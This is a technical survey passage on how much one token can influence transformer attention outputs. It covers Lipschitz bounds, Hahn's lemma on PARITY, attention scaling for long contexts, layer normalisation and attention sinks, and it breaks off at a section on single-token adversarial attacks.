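They also trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes, and heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly within a certain range of dataset sizes. This resembles the transition in the theory, though a finite model can't show a true phase transition.

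Specialisation in this sense is not what protects a classifier from a single-token flip. Specialised heads look for different features, but in the single-location task only one token carries any evidence, and replacing it removes that evidence however many heads there are. The heads that don't recognise the signal can even do harm. Under softmax, such a head still has to attend to something, which adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when the signal can point in opposite directions, ordinary softmax keeps a minimum error no matter how strong the signal is. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator fixes this for strong signals, because a head with low scores can then give all the tokens together a weight close to zero. (They note that redundant heads are harmless in another well-studied task, in-context regression, so the noise depends on the setting.)

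In the flip task, by contrast, heads could protect the prediction without specialising. Every token reveals the label, so heads that differ only by accident would still use separate evidence. Random starting weights may be enough to produce such differences, but the theory for the single-location task doesn't establish whether they persist through training on a task that one head can solve.

### Why worst-case bounds show no benefit

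The protection from several heads doesn't appear in the usual bounds on sensitivity. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use a bound in which the heads add up:

$$\text{Lip}(\text{all heads}) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert W_h \rVert \,\text{Lip}(\text{head } h)$$

Lip is the Lipschitz constant over a bounded set of inputs, and $W_h$ is the matrix that carries the output of head $h$ into the rest of the model. The bound for four equal heads is four times the bound for one. Yudin and colleagues bound the local Lipschitz constant with a sum of the same kind.

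The sum allows for one small change moving every head in the same direction. Take $H$ one-hot heads of strength 1. A small change in one token's value can move the output by $H$ times the size of the change if all the heads read that token, but only by the size of the change if each head reads a different token. When the heads' outputs agree, the combined output is $H$ times as large as one head's in either case, so the token's influence relative to the output is 1 in the first case and $1/H$ in the second. The bound is the same for both because it doesn't depend on which tokens the heads read or how their outputs line up. Castin and colleagues leave a finer estimate for several heads to future work.

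### What a second layer changes

A second layer can let more tokens influence the output, even when each layer has only one head. In the first layer, every position, including CLS, reads one token and adds that token's value to its own vector. In the second layer, CLS reads one of the other positions. The final CLS vector can therefore carry evidence from three tokens: the one CLS read in the first layer, the one at the position it reads in the second, and the one that position read in the first layer.

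If three different tokens have equal influence, switching one leaves an average of 1/3 and the prediction holds. But if CLS and the other position both attend to the same token in the first layer, that token makes two of the three contributions, and switching it brings the average to −1/3. If the second layer also attends to that token's position, and that position attended to itself in the first layer, the token makes all three contributions and the extra layer adds no protection. So the skip connection and the first round of mixing help only if they bring in different tokens.

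The exchange also tests a second-layer head less well. It replaces the input token at the position that gets the most attention, but much of the vector's content there may come from another token, which stays in place. Reporting the highest flip rate over both layers partly makes up for this, since it includes the first-layer heads. An exhaustive search would avoid the problem because it doesn't use attention weights to choose a token.

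*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for models with more than two layers. Li and colleagues repeated the true statement that Rafael Nadal is not good at basketball, then asked three GPT-2 models for his best sport. The 12-layer model switched its answer from tennis to basketball after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight, and the 36-layer model after eleven. Depth may not be the reason, though, because larger GPT-2 models also have more heads and longer vectors. Li and colleagues do derive a benefit of depth in theory, but for attention without softmax, where each layer acts like one step of gradient descent on the examples in the input. Their attack also differs from replacing one token among many that agree, because it adds whole sentences.

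Other work shows how depth can spread the influence of one token. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) studies an idealised transformer in which depth is continuous. When each token is a single number and the value weight is positive, the attention weights all tend to 0 or 1, and a few "leader" tokens end up driving the others. Changes to one token also spread through real models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a test on the language model Gemma 7B that changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best". The change disturbed the model's internal vectors much more when the text lacked its usual start marker, which absorbs attention and so limits mixing between tokens.

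### When many positions read the same token

Castin and colleagues show how large this spread can be within one layer. They measure the total change in the outputs as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all $n$ positions. If 25 of 100 positions have one-hot attention on the same token, a small change of size $\epsilon$ in that token's value appears in 25 outputs, and the total change is $\sqrt{25}\,\epsilon = 5\epsilon$. If a fixed fraction of the positions attend only to one token, the layer's sensitivity grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

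They also proved that sensitivity can grow no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant factor, as long as the token vectors stay within a fixed size. They built inputs that reach this rate in trained BERT models, using one distinct token and $n - 1$ identical ones. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, the sensitivity of BERT's attention layers grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, going from 16 tokens to 81 would multiply sensitivity by 1.5, compared with 2.25 at the worst-case rate. In trained GPT-2, growth sometimes exceeded $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the size of its token vectors changed with the length of the text.

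The $\sqrt{n}$ comes from counting outputs. Each output in the example changes by at most $\epsilon$, so the count matters only when a later step combines the positions, such as a final average or another layer of attention. A second-layer head that spreads its weight evenly over all 100 positions still gets a quarter of its input from the one token that 25 of them have copied. If all 100 had copied that token, spreading the weight evenly would offer no protection beyond what the skip connections preserve.

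## One token's influence in long inputs

The flip experiment used inputs of ten tokens. At that length, a token gets half of a head's attention if its score is 2.2 higher than all the others. In an input of 1,000 tokens, its score must be 6.9 higher to get the same share, because the attention is divided among 999 other tokens instead of nine. A head with fixed matrices can produce only a limited range of scores, so beyond some length no token can get a large weight.

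### A limit on every attention weight

Suppose that all scores lie between $-M$ and $M$. A token's exponentiated score is then at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the softmax total is at least $e^{-M}$, so

$$a_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{-M}} = \frac{e^{2M}}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $M = 2$, the bound is about 0.055, so no token can have more than 5.5% of the attention. With $M = 5$, the bound is 22, which places no limit on the weights because they never exceed 1. One token can dominate in that case, since a score of 5 against 999 scores of −5 gives a weight of 0.96. For $M = 5$, the bound falls to 0.055 only at about 400,000 tokens.

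Small weights also limit a token's influence. If no value vector is longer than $R$, the replacement formula implies that replacing one token moves the head's output by at most $4R\,e^{2M}/n$.

In the one-layer flip task, the finite vocabulary limits the scores. Long inputs also repeat tokens. If each label has ten tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens contains its highest-scoring token about 100 times. A token that replaces one of these copies has to score about 4.6 higher than the remaining copies to match their combined weight. Under hard attention, it would only have to score slightly higher than they do.

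### Hahn's lemma

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) extends the one-layer argument to any fixed number of heads and layers. Its Lemma 5 concerns a soft-attention transformer with fixed parameters that reads its answer from the last position. Exchanging any one symbol except the last in an input of length $n$ changes the final vector at that position by at most a constant divided by $n$, or $O(1/n)$. The last symbol is an exception because the skip connections carry it straight to the output.

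The proof goes through the layers one at a time. The vector at the changed position can change a lot, again because of the skip connection. Every other position receives the change only through attention, with a weight of at most $e^{2M}/n$. In the next layer, the changed position again contributes a large difference with a small weight. The other positions contribute differences of order $1/n$, and since the weights sum to 1, their weighted average is also of order $1/n$. The change at every other position therefore stays of order $1/n$, with a constant that grows with each layer.

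Hahn's written proof covers only the value path and leaves out changes in the attention weights. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) includes both, and one token's influence is still of order $1/n$.

The constant can be enormous. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, Hahn's bound is

$$\frac{H^L\, C^{2L} D}{n}, \qquad C = 2\,(1 + e^{2A} + \ell)$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two symbols' embeddings, $A$ is the limit on the scores, and $\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the small network after attention. If $A = 2$ and $\ell = 1$, then $C$ is about 113. With two layers and one head, the bound falls below $D$ only when the input is longer than about 160 million tokens. With 12 heads per layer, that takes about 24 billion. Actual influence may be far smaller than the bound, but the lemma can't tell us how small it is at practical lengths. Hahn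 himself cautions that the results need not limit real systems, which can have many heads and layers relative to the length of a sentence.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) has a similar result for changing a whole prefix. If a text of length $t$ follows the prefix, the change affects the output by at most a constant times the prefix length divided by $t^u$, for any chosen $u$ below 1.

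Hahn applied the lemma to PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, but in a long string it hardly changes the final vector. The model must therefore give nearly the same probabilities for two strings with opposite answers. Its predictions become no better than chance in cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low confidence in the correct answer.

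Perfect accuracy is still possible. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer transformer that solves PARITY at every length. For even $n$, its output before the final sigmoid is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ is a constant and the sign gives the answer. At $n = 100$ the magnitude of this output is at most 0.0002, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 0.50005.

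### Hard attention and PARITY

Hahn's lemma depends on attention weights shrinking as the input grows, and under hard attention they don't. A single zero in a string of ones can receive a hard-attention head's full weight at any input length. Hahn's Theorem 1 describes a different limitation of these models. For any hard-attention transformer and any fraction below 1, such as 99%, if the input is long enough, we can fix some of its bits so that at least that fraction remains free but the output depends on only a bounded number of the free bits. This bound does not grow with input length.

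The proof fixes some input bits to limit where the heads can attend. For each head and each possible query, Hahn ranks the positions by the highest score they could reach. If a highly ranked position is fixed at the value that gives it this score, the head will never attend to a lower-ranked position for that query. One fixed bit can limit many heads in this way. For the heads that remain, Hahn fixes a small share of the bits at random and proves that at least one choice limits them all.

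Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few input bits, so we can treat these vectors as the input to a transformer with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument removes all the layers. If each vector depends on at most $c$ bits before a step, then afterwards it depends on at most

$$c\,(2^c k H + 1)$$

bits, where $k$ is a number that the proof has to choose large enough. Even if $k$ were only 10, a model with one head per layer would go from 1 bit to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. Heads enter the formula as a factor, but each layer puts the previous result in an exponent. The bound is finite for any fixed model, but the inputs may have to be extremely long before it excludes anything.

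Hard attention therefore cannot compute PARITY on sufficiently long inputs. Some unfixed bit has no effect on the output, but flipping it changes the correct answer, so the model must be wrong either before or after the flip. This holds however large the parameters are. The same argument rules out computing a majority vote, because fixing 1% of the votes leaves the result open and nearly all the others have no effect on the output. A soft-attention head can compute the majority by averaging. The argument does not rule out checking whether every bit is one, because a single bit fixed to zero determines the answer.

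Amiri and colleagues applied the method to models that write out intermediate steps before answering. If the number of steps grows more slowly than the input length, fixing a vanishing share of the input determines every step and the answer. This result holds whether or not each position can attend to later ones.

### Scores that grow with length

The $1/n$ limit on soft attention applies when the range of scores stays the same as inputs get longer. Chiang and Cholak studied what happens when the range changes, using a task they call FIRST, which asks whether a string begins with a 1. If the first position has a score of $c$ and all the others have 0, its weight is $e^c/(e^c + n - 1)$, as in the earlier ten-token example. In a simple one-layer version of the model, the first bit reliably decides the answer only if $c > \log(n-1)$. The lead that the first position needs over the others grows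 by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length and reaches 13.8 at a million tokens. A model can fit short training strings without such a large lead. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of length 1,000, accuracy was barely better than guessing.

To fix this, they multiply all scores by $\log n$. The exponentiated score $e^{c \log n}$ is then $n^c$, and with $c = 1$ the first position gets a weight of $n/(2n-1)$, just over one half at every length. With this change, models solved the 1,000-bit test perfectly for every training length tried. In English–Vietnamese translation, when models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, scaling raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences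 had the same range of lengths.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, calculated how strong the scaling has to be in a simplified layer. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token, and the model multiplies all scores by $\gamma \log n$. Its weight on itself is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-\gamma(1-\rho)}}$$

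As $n$ grows, attention becomes uniform if $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, while above this threshold each token attends only to itself. The table uses $\rho = 0.5$, so the threshold is 2.

| Scores multiplied by | Top weight, 1,000 tokens | Top weight, 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 at every length | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| $\log n$ | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| $2\log n$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $3\log n$ | 0.97 | 0.999 |

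The all-or-nothing outcome comes partly from assuming that every other token has the same score. When Chen and colleagues let the scores fall into separate ranges, they found an intermediate regime in which attention concentrates on a small group of tokens. Several methods for long inputs already use similar scaling. Chen and colleagues list a factor of $\log n$ for Qwen, a family of language models, and $(\log n)^2$ for YaRN, a method for extending a model's context length.

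In other analyses, the critical factor is $\sqrt{\log n}$. The factor depends on how the scores are distributed. For one token to dominate, its score after scaling must exceed the typical score by roughly $\log n$. If its lead before scaling is constant, the factor has to grow like $\log n$. But if the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the highest already leads by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough.

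Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, generalize this by counting how many other tokens score within each distance of the top score. Below the critical factor, attention does not separate the leading tokens, and above it, attention entropy collapses. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes the different laws to the geometry of the scores, and finds that the factor must grow like a power of $n$ when keys are spread evenly over a sphere.

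None of these analyses tests token replacement, but they suggest that input length alone won't limit one token's influence in a model that scales its attention scores. If the scaling is strong enough to keep one token's weight near 1, that token can still determine the head's output in an input of a million tokens.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is another way around the lemma. It divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can magnify a tiny difference. For example, it turns the output pair 0.0002 and −0.0002 into 1 and −1. Chiang and Cholak used this to give their PARITY model as much confidence as they wanted for inputs of any length.

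Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the magnification, so Hahn's lemma applies again. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on input length from this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. Suppose a model must output at least $\xi$ for one label and at most $-\xi$ for the other. A flip that changes the label must then move the output by at least $2\xi$, but the lemma allows a movement of at most $K/n$ for some constant $K$. When $n > K/(2\xi)$, the model cannot meet this requirement for any task in which some flip changes the label.

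That length may be far beyond any used in practice. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value in Chiang and Cholak's experiments, one normalisation step can magnify differences about 316 times. Kövér and colleagues bound the combined magnification for 12 layers at about $10^{30}$.

### Average sensitivity and what transformers learn

The $1/n$ limit applies equally to FIRST and PARITY, yet transformers learn FIRST easily and PARITY only with difficulty. Hahn and Rofin explain the difference through average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length $n$, and dividing it by $n$ gives the chance that flipping a random bit in a random string changes the output. The table compares four functions on strings of 101 bits.

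| Function | Output is 1 if | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Strings no single flip can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | the number of ones is even | 101 | 101 | None |
| MAJORITY | ones outnumber zeros | 8.0 | 51 | 84% |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| OR | any bit is 1 | Almost 0 | 101 | All but 102 strings |

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer can have high average sensitivity on long inputs only if it has large parameters or its layer normalisation divides by very small numbers. A slight random change to the parameters usually destroys the resulting magnification. For outputs of 1 and −1, such a change produces an average squared error of at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, provided the model is wide enough and the input long enough. For PARITY this bound is close to 1, the same error as always answering 0. For MAJORITY, whose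 average sensitivity grows like $\sqrt{n}$, the bound goes to zero. To learn PARITY, training therefore has to find a very small region of parameter values. Multiplying the first layer's scores by $\log n$ does not remove this difficulty, though it helps with FIRST.

Their experiments support this. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, fragility rose steadily with length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower and rose little for MAJORITY and FIRST. They also trained models on part of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions. When the models filled in the remaining labels, the resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. PARITY became easy when a model wrote down the parity of each successive prefix, because each step then depends on only two bits: the previous answer and the next input.

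Kövér and colleagues look at the whole distribution of sensitivity across inputs instead of its average. They prove that even with $\varepsilon = 0$, almost every choice of parameters gives a transformer with many strings that no single flip can change, once inputs are long enough. For vectors of $D$ numbers and $L$ layers, there are at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

such strings. PARITY and FIRST have none, so a randomly chosen transformer almost surely fails on both at sufficient length. MAJORITY has exponentially many, so the theorem does not exclude it.

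The theorem covers only very long inputs, so its result for FIRST doesn't contradict the experiments in which Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. With the dimensions that Hahn and Rofin give for the language model LLaMA 7B, 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, the formula gives about $n^{59}$. That exceeds the total number of bit strings of length $n$ until $n$ passes about 530, so the guarantee can't hold for shorter inputs. The proof also concerns random parameters, so it doesn't show whether training keeps the same bias, though it did in the experiments by Kövér and colleagues.

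### Low on average, high for one token

FIRST is the simplest function with low average sensitivity and one decisive token. Flipping a random bit in a 1,000-bit string changes the answer with probability 0.001, but flipping the first bit always changes it.

The decisive token can also depend on the input. Hahn and Rofin describe a head that computes OR by scoring every 1 as $\log n$ and every 0 as $-\log n$. In a string of 1,000 zeros, changing any bit to 1 gives that position a weight of 0.999, so every position can change the output. In a string with 500 ones, each 1 has a weight of about 0.002, and removing one leaves the other 499 with almost all the attention.

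Most random strings resemble the second case. Hahn and Rofin prove that on nearly all of them, the change in a first-layer head's weights, summed over all $n$ possible flips, grows only like $\log n$, however large the scores are. With the constants in their proof, the average change per flip is at most about 0.002 for a string of a million bits. On the string of zeros, the total is at least $n - 2$.

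The unanimous inputs in the flip experiment are more like the string of zeros. Such uniform strings are extremely rare among random strings, so easy flips on them barely raise average sensitivity.

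## Attention sinks: high weight with little influence

In many pretrained language models, the first token usually gets the highest weight in a head, whatever the text. This token is often a start marker that the software adds to every input. In that case, swapping the top tokens of two texts, as in the flip experiment, would replace the start marker with an identical one and change nothing.

Such tokens are attention sinks, a special case of concentrated attention. Yudin and colleagues point out that a head can be close to one-hot on every input without having a sink, because the token that gets most of the weight may differ from one input to the next.

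### A weight of 0.95 on a near-zero value

Suppose a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.95, and the marker's value is 0.02. The other tokens share the remaining 0.05 and all have a value of 1. The output is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.069$$

Suppose a marker token receives 95% of the attention and has a value of 0.02, while the other tokens share the remaining 5% and each have a value of 1. The output is 0.069, of which the marker contributes 0.019 and the other tokens contribute 0.05. If the other tokens all had a value of −1 instead, the output would be −0.031, so the tokens with 5% of the attention determine its sign.

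Removing the marker has a much larger effect, because softmax then shares all the attention among the other tokens and the output rises from 0.069 to 1. The marker adds almost nothing to the output itself, but it makes the other tokens' contributions twenty times smaller. Whether it has little influence depends on what replaces it. Another token with the same score and a near-zero value would barely change the output, while a low-scoring token would have nearly the same effect as removal.

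A sink can also have a sizeable value without carrying any information about the text. In most language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token attends only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, its key and value are the same for every text.

Finally, a token can dominate a head the model doesn't need, like many of those in the earlier head-removal experiments. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies in which zeroing more than a quarter of the heads preserved accuracy.

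### How common sinks are

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. They used natural text, random tokens, and a single repeated token as input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
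| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Attention sinks still form on random tokens, so they don't depend on meaning. They disappear on repeated tokens in three of the models because these models encode position only in the attention scores, which leaves every copy of a token with the same vector. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so its first token still differs from the rest.

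A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. With a threshold of 0.8, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* finds sinks in 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. So in most heads of the two larger models, the first token receives over 80% of the attention on average.

The first token becomes an attention sink early in the network. In Llama 2 7B, the attention it receives is low at first and jumps around the second layer, along with the length of its vector, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026). Gu and colleagues found a similarly long vector in Llama 3 8B, but the keys and values computed from it are unusually short. The token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

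### A way to switch a head off

A softmax head has to attend to something even when the text contains nothing it needs. On one explanation, the sink gives it a harmless place to put that weight. If the sink's value is zero, the replacement formula reduces the head's output to

$$o = (1 - a_{\text{sink}})\, m$$

where $m$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Fu and colleagues describe the factor $1 - a_{\text{sink}}$ as a hidden gate. A weight of 0.95 on the sink leaves the gate 5% open.

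A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows this pattern. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Among the value vectors available to the head, the start marker's has the smallest norm and the apostrophe's has the largest.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single head on a task that requires this kind of switching. The head had to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others, so it couldn't simply stay off. In every run they tested, it learned to send the first group to a sink with a near-zero value. They also prove that a strong sink must have a small value if the head is to output almost nothing. If the sink gets a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value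 is longer than $V$, then

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $V = 1$, the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.063.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the predicted small values occur in BERT, vision transformers, LLaMA and OLMo. According to the survey, nobody has yet explained how training shrinks them.

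Some sinks do more than turn a head off. Fesser and colleagues found two types of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Some, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which the researchers call broadcasting. When they trained another vision transformer with a learned gate on its heads, the near-zero sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, as we would expect if the gate made them unnecessary. But broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 per image to 3.80.

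Some newer language models no longer need a real token for this purpose. GPT-OSS adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, while Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a learned gate. According to Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 each use one of these designs. Many heads in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B are still mostly inactive, but the first token no longer absorbs their attention. A head's largest attention weight is therefore hard to compare between older and newer designs.

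### Protection against over-mixing

Mixing too much information between positions makes their vectors alike. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that sinks slow this process. The earlier test in Gemma 7B fits this proposal, because changing one word caused more disturbance without the start marker.

If this explanation is right, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, because longer texts allow more mixing. The paper tested this by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on stretches of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. The rise from 46% to 78% of heads across the Llama 3.1 models also fits the explanation, since larger models have more layers in which mixing can occur.

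The evidence from model size is weaker, because those three models differ in more than depth. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size in only one, Pythia. The switching-off and over-mixing explanations are compatible, because a head that is off does no mixing. Switching off describes what a sink does for one head, and preventing over-mixing describes what many such heads do for the whole model.

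### A by-product of softmax training

Gu and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in how they compute attention. Sinks appeared in 18% of heads with softmax, 0.4% with unnormalised sigmoid weights, and 30% with normalised sigmoid weights. The models predicted text about equally well. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

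So normalisation matters, but this doesn't rule out the off-switch explanation. The weights in an unnormalised sigmoid head don't have to sum to one, so the head can turn off by giving every token a weight near zero instead of putting the weight on a sink.

In another experiment, they gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key, with 73% of heads concentrating on it and none on the first token. They then repeated the experiment with larger fixed values. At the largest size in one series, only 1.5% of heads still concentrated on the extra key, and 26% concentrated on the first token again. This suggests that training favours putting attention where it has no effect, and that heads use the first token when no better option is available.

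Varre and colleagues explain the concentration differently. They extend their polarization theorem to heads that add the same fixed vector at every position, and conclude that every position ends up attending to the same token, the one that was initially most useful. Such a head could also add the vector by spreading its attention evenly.

However, in their model the winning token's value vector keeps growing as its weight rises, while the first token in Llama 3 8B has an unusually short value vector. The theorem therefore fits broadcasting sinks better than off switches. It may explain why attention settles on one token, but it does not by itself explain the near-zero values.

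### The induction experiment

To see whether the choice of attention function affects sinks in a complete transformer, Varre and colleagues trained two-layer models with one to eight heads. Each input has 13 tokens: a start marker, a run of random tokens, a cue that refers to one of them, and the token that came right after that one in the run. For example, if the run contains D, K, A, F, the correct answer to the cue for K is A. First-layer heads typically attend to the previous token, so A's position receives the information that K came before it. A second-layer head, called an induction head, can then use this information to find A.

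The model can only guess the random tokens, so a second-layer head has nothing to look up at those positions. Varre and colleagues count such a head as a sink head if it puts, on average, more than 90% of its attention weight on the first token at those positions. They kept only models that predicted the final token correctly more than 95% of the time.

Positive, normalised attention functions, including softmax and normalised sigmoid, consistently produced more sink heads than their unnormalised versions. They also produced more than the linear and MLP functions, whose weights can be negative. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' result on real text and can be interpreted in the same two ways.

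The training loss also affected whether sinks formed. The main version included a penalty for poor predictions on the random tokens, with a weight of 0.2. When Varre and colleagues removed this penalty, almost no sinks formed under any attention function, and the heads duplicated one another. Sinks in this task therefore depend on training the model to make steady, uninformed guesses where nothing is predictable. Both explanations are consistent with this result, because without the penalty, nothing trains a head to be off at those positions, and no error there pushes its scores apart.

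### Softmax and sigmoid models with 7 billion parameters

Varre and colleagues also compared two pretrained 7-billion-parameter language models from *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024). The models were trained with matched settings and computing power, but one has softmax heads and the other has unnormalised sigmoid heads. Varre and colleagues ran both on up to 256 tokens from each of 1,000 samples of the Pile, a large text collection, and scored every head by the average share of attention on its max-logit token.

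The softmax heads were clearly more concentrated. Varre and colleagues show the two distributions in a plot without giving averages, and they didn't try single-token flips on these models. We can't infer flip rates from concentration, because the measure treats all max-logit tokens alike. A head that puts 95% of its weight on a start marker scores as high as one that puts 95% on the word that decides how a film review is classified. Recording how often the max-logit token was also the first token, and the norm of its value vector, would separate the two cases.

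### Attention weight as a measure of importance

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights show which words matter, mostly in older text classifiers built on recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared each word's attention weight with how much the output changed when they left that word out. The average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their datasets, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They could also often find very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction.

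Replacing the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately raised the correlation by about 0.375. Transformers also mix information across tokens. After the first layer, a value can draw on several tokens, so a high weight on a position need not mean a high weight on the word there. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) likewise finds that attention tracks the importance of the vectors it reads better than it tracks the importance of the input words.

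Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without retraining the rest of the model, which had learned to work with the original ones. They also trained models with the attention weights fixed to be equal. On one news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the choice of weights hardly mattered there. On a diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The learned weights also helped a simpler model that read each word in isolation, which suggests that they contain some information about which words are important.

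Serrano and Smith found that deleting a single item seldom changed a model's decision. They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. Removing the items with the highest attention weights first usually took fewer removals than removing items at random. But for 10 of their 16 models with context-mixing encoders, ranking items by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention weight in more than half of the texts.

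Sinks make the problem worse, since the largest weight may go to a token with no content. One correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the token's value vector. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that only some sinks are computationally active. But Shijo and Yoshihama showed that this product can differ widely from the effect of deleting a token. In the opening example, the product is 0.019 for the start marker, but deleting the marker changes the output by 0.931.

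### Changing the sink itself

Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models but left its attention weight in place. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed in strong sink heads | Zeroed in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

Zeroing the first token's value made no difference in strong sink heads, which give that token an average weight above 0.75. Zeroing it in every head lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 75 to 50, although Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible. The first token's value therefore matters in the heads that attend to it less, the opposite of what one would expect from the attention weights.

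Fesser and colleagues ran similar tests on vision transformers and measured how much the final vectors of the image patches changed. For near-zero sinks, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink value from another image had little effect. Inserting an ordinary token's value, or removing attention to the sink, was much more disruptive. For broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with a sink value from another image had much less. Even these sinks therefore seem to add mostly the same vector whatever the image shows.

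Removing the sink token can severely degrade a language model's predictions. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a small model trained on inputs that always began with the same start marker. Removing the marker cut the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as its sink, and leaving out the marker hardly changed its loss. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may depend on its start token even if it can do without many of the heads that attend to it.

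Someone who can edit only the text cannot remove the marker, but may be able to make a head attend to something else. In the example with a weight of 0.95 on the marker, suppose a new token with a value of −1 replaces an ordinary token with negligible weight. If the new token scores as high as the marker, it gets a weight of about 0.49, and the output goes from 0.069 to −0.45. Even if it scores 2.6 lower than the marker and gets only 6.5% of the attention, it still makes the output negative. It has to outweigh the other ordinary tokens, but the marker does little to offset it despite its large weight.

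## Single-token attacks and defences in larger models

Researchers have changed the predictions of models much larger than those in the flip experiment by altering one image patch or one word. A single token can therefore decide the output, but concentrated attention may not be the reason, because a small patch can also fool a convolutional network, an older type of image model that has no attention weights. To establish the cause, researchers have to trace the altered token's effect through the attention weights, or change how attention is distributed and check whether one token then does more or less harm. Most of the attack studies date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards.

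### One patch that draws every query

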